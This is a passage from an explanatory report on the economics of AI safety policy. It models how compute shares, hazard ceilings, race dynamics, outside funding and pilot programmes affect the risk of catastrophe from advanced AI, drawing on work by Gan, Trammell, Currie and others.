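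Gan uses the same one-fifth rate for a lab that keeps half of its compute in capability research. Raising safety's share from 5 to 14.5 percent by taking compute from customers speeds up capability research by less than 2 percent, and the takeoff period ends about six days earlier. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 58.7 percent, compared with 58.1 percent without the spillover. The same spillover matters far more under the AI Futures Project's rule because so little other capability research remains. Governments therefore need to know more about spillovers from safety research when they limit capability research more strictly.

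In Gan's model, the regulator may take only a limited amount of service away from customers. If safety research also advances capability, the takeoff period ends earlier, and customers sooner get the compute that capability research no longer needs. Safety research therefore takes less service from them than it seemed to. A regulator who knew this could require more safety research and lower the probability of catastrophe to about 53 percent, which is below the best result without this spillover.

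A regulator who doesn't know whether the spillover exists has to choose a rule that stays within the limit either way, which leaves 58.7 percent. Not knowing how productive safety research is matters much less. In Gan's ten cases without a spillover, the rule chosen in advance always comes within 0.3 percentage points of the best rule in the set he tested. This suggests that regulators should measure spillovers before they fix compute shares, but the result comes from a model of one lab with no rival that reacts, and the one-fifth rate is an assumption.

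### When danger is what holds a developer back

Developers can offset safety gains even if the research has no capability value. Trammell shows this with a single lab that chooses how far to push capability, C, after outsiders have done an amount S of safety work. The lab maximises

e^(−C/S) · (C + k).

The first factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The second is what the lab gains if it avoids one. Here k is how much better the lab considers life without the new AI than a catastrophe. When S is larger than k, the lab's best choice is C = S − k, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−(1 − k/S)).

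If k is zero, the chance of survival is 37 percent however much safety work outsiders do, because the lab offsets all of it by raising capability. If k is positive, which Trammell considers more typical, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. With k at 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 leads the lab to triple capability, which raises the risk from 39 to 53 percent. If capability stayed the same, the risk would fall to 22 percent.

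This extreme result depends on extra capability never losing its value to the lab. Trammell contrasts this case with flying. Nobody would board airliners that crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so making planes safer at first led to more flying and therefore more crashes. Once people flew routinely, they had little more to gain from recklessness, and further safety work lowered the risk.

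The same pattern appears in a model where people value extra consumption less as they grow richer. In *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a planner chooses how long to use an AI that adds 10 percent a year to growth but might kill everyone. In the model, a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The table gives solutions to Currie's equation when γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 2.

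| Hazard per year of use | Years of use the planner chooses | Risk of extinction | Risk if use stayed at 4.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 4.5 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 11.0 | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| 0.25% | 17.7 | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.125% | 24.5 | 3.0% | 0.6% |

Halving the yearly hazard from 1 percent raises the total risk. Safety researchers have to remove about three-quarters of that hazard before people are safer than at the start. The planner is still right to accept the extra risk, because people get many more years of rapid growth in return. Safer AI never leaves Currie's planner worse off, but it sometimes does in the version with two competing teams.

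One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that this applied to AI yet. Developers can relax only if fear of an accident is holding them back, and the commenter saw little sign of that. If they are already going as fast as they can, the net effect of safety work equals its gross effect. Trammell largely agreed about the present but expected restraint to grow as systems became more dangerous. Anthropic has already shown some restraint by delaying releases. If a company waits for its safety measures to catch up before a release, better measures let it release sooner.

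### Cheaper safety in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to trade safety gains for speed. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the worst case, in which every company learns of a safety breakthrough, but the systems they deploy a few years later are as risky as before. Whether this happens depends on what was keeping safety low before the breakthrough.

In the best-known race model, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, reducing the capability a team must give up for a given level of safety is an effective way to lower the risk of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model's rules. Each team's score is its capability minus the safety it chooses, the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. The losers receive a fraction 1 − e of the winner's payoff, where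 e is the enmity between the teams.

When two teams know each other's capability, the leader picks the highest safety level that still deters the other from cutting corners to overtake. That level is the leader's head start divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. A head start of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4, or a 60 percent chance of disaster. If researchers halve the speed lost to each unit of safety, the follower has to cut its own safety twice as far to overtake. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.8, which reduces the chance of disaster to 20 percent. It does so because it already wanted more safety and would gain nothing from going faster once it was sure of winning.

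In most real contests, a faster developer can still improve its odds of winning. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers who buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and higher performance makes safety harder to achieve. The next table shows solutions to their equations for two identical developers, each of which starts with a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If a disaster happens, each loses half of what winning is worth. Research then doubles the odds of safety for a given amount of compute.

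| | Before | After the research, same compute | After developers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety compute (index) | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Performance compute (index) | 100 | 100 | 201 |
| Chance that either causes a disaster | 36% | 21% | 29% |

The developers double their spending on performance, because winning is worth more when a disaster is less likely to spoil it. They also cut their safety compute by an eighth. Together these responses cancel a little over half of the gain. (The table assumes that safety and performance each rise with the square root of compute, and that 1 percent more performance lowers the odds of safety by 1 percent.)

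A safety advance can increase the total risk of disaster if rivals who were waiting for a technology to become safer respond by deploying it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy the most powerful version of a technology now, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait until they understand it better. In an example with fairly low enmity and one state slightly ahead, both wait if the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt. Below about 17 percent, both deploy it immediately. Suppose a safety advance lowers that chance from 21 to 16 percent. Solving the example at those two values shows the total risk rising from about 4 to about 17 percent. Further safety advances then reduce the total risk, because both states are already deploying the most powerful version immediately.

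Greater hostility makes the rivals deploy riskier versions, so safety advances start to help at a higher level of danger. Safety research is therefore less likely to backfire between bitter rivals than between cautious ones, but greater hostility still raises the total risk or, at best, leaves it unchanged.

The effect of giving firms more resources also depends on how many are competing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, and also makes it more dangerous if the number of firms is above a critical size. With few firms, the extra resources can improve safety, according to a summary of the paper by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026). For example, a subsidy could make AI safer if two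 companies are competing but more dangerous if ten are.

### Outside money that replaces a firm's own

In the table based on Jensen and colleagues' model, developers cut their own safety compute when outside research made it more productive. The same can happen when a government or charity pays for safety work directly. Suppose a company plans to spend $1 billion on safety, and a foundation then funds $300 million of the research the company had planned. If the company cuts its budget by $200 million, total safety spending rises by only $100 million, and the foundation has paid $3 for each extra dollar of safety work.

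The company might move the $200 million to capability research. For a company with Anthropic's compute bill in mid-2026, that would increase capability compute by only about 1 percent but cut the planned safety budget by a fifth. The main harm from displacement is therefore the lost safety work.

Nobody knows how much outside funding for AI safety displaces companies' own spending. The effect should be small for research that companies would not have funded anyway, such as work that mostly benefits their competitors or the public. Trammell notes that companies are also less likely to be working already on the safety of systems that are still years away, so outside funders displace less there. But the risk of encouraging deployment is greatest for that research, because it could lead companies to release a system they would otherwise have held back as unsafe. Funders could avoid that risk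 by improving the safety of systems that companies are about to deploy anyway, but companies have the most reason to do that work themselves.

A legal minimum for safety compute can prevent displacement only if it is higher than what companies would otherwise choose. The AI Futures Project's starting minimum of 5 percent is close to Anthropic's present level, so a company at that level could cut little. If companies met the minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits, some of those donations would probably replace internal safety research.

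### Making the gains harder to offset

Some safety work gives developers little scope to move faster. An evaluation showing that a model is dangerous doesn't make the model more useful, and may persuade a company to hold it back. The commenter who questioned Trammell's argument thinks much technical safety research has a similar benefit, because it helps developers agree on how large the risks are. Without that agreement, the developer who most underestimates the danger is the one likely to press ahead.

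Governments can also limit the response directly. If a law caps capability at a level companies have already reached, they can't respond to better safety by building more capable systems. In the example from Trammell's model, the risk then falls from 39 to 22 percent, the full gross effect. But under a cap on risk, such as the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent a month, a company at the limit could respond to each safety advance by building a more capable system until its risk was back at 1 percent. Safety research would then bring the benefits of AI sooner but would not reduce the monthly risk unless the government also lowered the limit.

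The AI Futures Project proposes a duty to publish safety research. This would discourage deliberate spillovers, but any capability advance that did result would reach every competitor. The project also suggests an alternative, in which auditors estimate how much a company would gain by building the findings into its best models, and regulators adjust the safety minimum to allow for the spillover. These estimates would be uncertain, but Gan's results suggest that even knowing whether a substantial spillover exists could be valuable.

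Developers' responses can also add to the gross effect. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed leads its rivals to slow down too. Research that makes caution easier to practise or prove could therefore lower the risk by more than its direct effect on any one system. But safety research alone may not end a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. Even if that level rises almost as fast as the firms can advance, there is an equilibrium in which both always race, because neither gains by slowing down alone.

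## Setting budgets when effectiveness is unknown

A government has to choose a safety budget before anyone knows how much the spending will achieve or how far developers will offset it. It can do this in two ways, which can lead to very different budgets. It could weight each possible level of effectiveness by its likelihood and choose the budget with the best average result. Or it could promise to keep the risk below some level and spend enough to do so even if safety work turns out to be weak.

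### Averages and guarantees

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, and the government wants to reduce it to 2.5 percent or less. Each $100 billion of safety spending either halves the remaining risk or reduces it by a tenth, and the two possibilities are equally likely.

| Total spending | Risk if safety work is strong | Risk if it is weak | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 2.5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
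| $675 billion | 0.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| $1.32 trillion | 0.001% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

Spending $675 billion meets the risk target on average, but the actual risk is either far below the target or nearly twice the target. Guaranteeing that the target is met costs about twice as much, and most of that money is wasted if safety work is highly effective.

If there is also a 1 percent chance that the spending achieves nothing, the budget that meets the target on average rises only to about $700 billion, but no budget can guarantee the target any more. A guarantee has to hold at the worst level of effectiveness that the government can't rule out, however unlikely, whereas an average weights each level by its probability.

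Both approaches are limited by the lack of evidence. Averaging requires a probability for each level of effectiveness, and Jones's simulations assumed that every value in a range was equally likely. A guarantee requires a minimum level of effectiveness, which nobody has established.

### Promising both safety and speed

Gan works out what a regulator would need to know to make two promises at once. The first is that the hazard of losing control over AI will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead.

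In the main scenario, the most capable model of the takeoff period would have a state hazard of 2.82 per month if nobody had learned anything about safety. That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If a lab puts all its compute into safety and research is as productive as in Gan's fit to the AI Futures Project's example, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, the normal 18 plus 12 of permitted delay.

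If safety research is only half as productive, the same learning takes 34.4 months, which is too long. The two promises become incompatible when productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. In general, the takeoff period must last at least

ln(h/c) / (a · r)

months. Here h is the final model's state hazard without any safety knowledge, c is the ceiling, a is productivity relative to the fitted value, and r is the fastest possible rate of learning at the fitted value, 0.236 a month in the scenario. Pausing, slowing down or changing the order of the research doesn't help, because the lab still has to acquire the same knowledge.

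A regulator who knows only that productivity is at least half the fitted value has to relax one of the promises. By the same formula, the regulator would have to raise the ceiling to at least 0.082 a month or extend the permitted delay to at least 16.4 months.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that all compute goes to safety for the whole period, which leaves none for developing the final model. So a lab with productivity above 0.57 may still be unable to keep both promises.

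### Learning first, then developing as usual

Gan shows that the promises can be compatible by constructing a policy that keeps both. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and stops advancing capability. It then follows the normal development path, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total to go at its original speed, instead of half, and the other seven-eighths goes to safety.

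Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. The policy reduces risk by more than this comparison shows, because the risk at full speed would be above 75 percent if safety research were that unproductive.

This leaves customers with no services for 30 months, so they lose all the value they would have had in the first two years and 13 percent of the value over five years. The five-year loss is much smaller because compute and model quality grow so fast that most of the value comes later.

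It is unknown whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69. Most of this gap exists because the minimum-time formula leaves out step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model. The constructed policy must also control that hazard, which takes one more halving.

A lab can keep its hazard at or below the ceiling and still face a high total risk. If its hazard stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The constructed policy has a much lower total risk because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

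### What the theorems prove and what the scenario assumes

Gan proves the minimum-time formula for any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard. This implies that if productivity could be arbitrarily low, no policy can guarantee such a ceiling by any deadline. Gan also proves an exact test for whether a policy of learning first and then repeating the normal path keeps both promises. These results don't depend on the 75 percent figure or any other number in the scenario, but they do depend on the model's assumptions that safety knowledge lowers all later hazard in the same proportion and that learning has a maximum speed.

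The 57-fold reduction, the 17.2 months, the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69, the 8 percent risk and the 13 percent loss all come from the scenario, and some change a lot with its assumptions. If half of safety knowledge stops applying as models advance, the constructed policy requires productivity of 1.07, more than the fitted value. With a normal takeoff period of 36 months, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers lose 43 percent of five-year services under the policy.

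The threshold of 0.57 also depends on the guess that half of safety learning uses dedicated compute. With the same ceiling, the threshold falls to 0.35 if all learning uses such compute and rises to 1.16 if only a tenth does. At 1.16, no policy could keep both promises even at the fitted productivity. A regulator therefore needs evidence about both how productive safety research is now and how much extra compute speeds it up.

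Starting from a lower risk makes no difference if the ceiling is lowered in proportion. But if the ceiling stays at 0.0492 a month and the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.35, so the promises are much easier to keep.

If safety research disappoints, a regulator who insists on the ceiling has to accept more delay. A lab that slows down just enough to stay under it needs 25 months of extra time at half the fitted productivity and 52 at a quarter. In the second case the ceiling actually raises the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, because the lab spends so many more months in danger. Fixed minimum shares of compute for safety and customers would instead lower it by 15 points and keep the delay to a year. (Gan holds the full-speed risk at 75 percent in this comparison.)

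### Choosing an allocation by its largest regret

A regulator can also decide in advance how much service customers will give up, then ask how best to use that sacrifice. In the companion paper on compute, Gan lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would normally receive during the takeoff period, or 0.37 percent of their services over five years. If the lab takes the compute from customers and gives safety a constant share, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it concentrates the safety research early, the probability falls to 51 percent for the same loss of services. The lab then starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and returns to the usual 5 percent by the middle of the capability range.

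Capability research keeps its normal share, so nothing is delayed. Learning first and then developing as usual costs customers about 35 times as much, but at the fitted productivity it leaves a risk of only 2 percent. Choosing between them depends on how much safety is worth, which Gan's models don't include.

Gan uses regret to choose an allocation without knowing how safety research works. An allocation's regret is the risk it leaves minus the risk under the best feasible allocation the regulator could have chosen with full knowledge. Gan considers 13 versions of the safety technology and picks the constant allocation with the smallest maximum regret across them. This allocation gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers. The table shows some of the results, assuming that customers can use the compute freed when capability research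 ends.

| Version of the safety technology | Risk at full speed | Risk under the chosen allocation | Regret, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter of the productivity | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| Half of the knowledge carries over to stronger models | 87.4% | 77.1% | 0 |
| Danger continues after the takeoff period | 99.98% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Learning depends on the amount of safety compute, and safety research also advances capability | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |

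An allocation can have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. When safety research is a quarter as productive, the chosen allocation has no regret because no other allocation the regulator could afford does better, but it still leaves a 97 percent chance of catastrophe.

Knowing in advance whether the capability spillover discussed earlier exists would cut the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while knowing whether productivity is weak would not reduce it at all. Productivity makes little difference here because the service budget is fixed. Once a regulator has decided how much customers should give up, it would divide the compute in nearly the same way whether safety research is strong or weak. Knowing productivity is far more useful when the regulator is still setting that budget, which is why productivity decides everything in the result on ceilings.

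### Paying to find out

Suppose a safety programme costs $100 billion and has a 20 percent chance of working. If it works, it lowers the risk of extinction by about 12 in 100,000, a reduction worth about $400 billion to Americans at $10 million a life. Otherwise it achieves nothing. The expected benefit is $80 billion, which is less than the cost, so the government shouldn't fund the whole programme at once.

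It could instead spend $5 billion on a pilot that reveals whether the programme works and, if it does, delivers a twentieth of the benefit. The table gives each plan's benefit minus its cost.

| Plan | If the programme works (20%) | If it doesn't (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Spend $100 billion at once | +$300 billion | −$100 billion | −$20 billion |
| Run the pilot and stop | +$15 billion | −$5 billion | −$1 billion |
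| Run the pilot and expand only if it works | +$300 billion | −$5 billion | +$56 billion |

The pilot's direct effect is worth less than its cost, but the pilot is still well worth funding because it lets the government spend the other $95 billion only if that money will do some good.

A real pilot's result can be wrong. If this one is wrong a fifth of the time, the plan is still worth about $29 billion on average. If it is wrong two-fifths of the time, the plan is worth about $3 billion, and if it is no better than a coin toss, the pilot loses money. Waiting for the result also makes later spending less effective, but even if the delay halved what the remaining $95 billion could achieve, the plan would be worth $18 billion with a pilot that was always right.

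The example also shows that averaging the best budgets for each case can give a bad budget. Someone who knew whether the programme worked would spend either $100 billion or nothing, and the probability-weighted average of those budgets is $20 billion. But spending $20 billion without knowing loses $4 billion on average, if benefits are proportional to spending. The 8.1 percent of GDP from Jones's simulations is the same kind of average, because each run assumes that effectiveness is known. So even apart from the error in units, it is not the best budget for a government that doesn't know how effective spending is.

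A pilot has to test something that can be learned on a small budget. If spending lowers the risk only above some threshold, for example, a small budget may not lower it at all. The government would learn more by testing whether a method works on particular models, as in the randomised study of safety teams described earlier.

Gan's results on ceilings put a rough value on such evidence. A regulator who can only rule out productivity below 0.69 needs a policy that gives up 13 percent of five-year services. If new evidence rules out anything below the fitted value, 7.5 months of learning is enough, customers can keep about 39 percent of compute afterwards, and the loss falls to 4.1 percent. The services preserved are worth nearly three times all those customers would receive in a normal 18-month takeoff period. Part of the reduction comes from accepting more risk, since at the fitted productivity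 the second policy leaves an 8 percent risk, compared with 2 percent for the first.

### Whether a regulator could keep the promises

A ceiling on hazard is hard to enforce when nobody can observe the hazard. Gan assumes that outside assessors measure it accurately. If the true hazard were ten times their estimate, the productivity needed to keep both promises would rise from at least 0.57 to at least 0.90 of the fitted value. An error that large is plausible, since Japanese and American analysts' estimates for similar nuclear reactors differ about tenfold, even with much better data. A regulator can check a fixed division of compute more directly, although it would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. The division also would not guarantee any particular level of risk.

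The 12-month deadline represents a foreign rival that never reacts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that starts six months behind and develops at full speed. A monthly ceiling then lowers the leading country's own risk but raises the risk to the world. The ceiling slows the leader most towards the end of the takeoff period, when the rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

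Both countries could agree to pause, but each would need time to respond if it caught the other cheating. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret effort could catch up. The rival needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability at the start of the pause, but fewer than six after two years. In Gan's example, the countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring to sustain the agreement for 18.9 months. That would be long enough for a year of learning, but the figure depends on assumed monitoring costs and on how much each country values the lead.

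Companies may not comply either. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs competing for a commercial prize. Without a limit on capability research, they finish the takeoff period in 18 months. A common limit, chosen to serve their joint interest, would extend the period to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 percent. If only one lab adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no speed limit and no penalties, so Gan expects the labs to move as fast as before.
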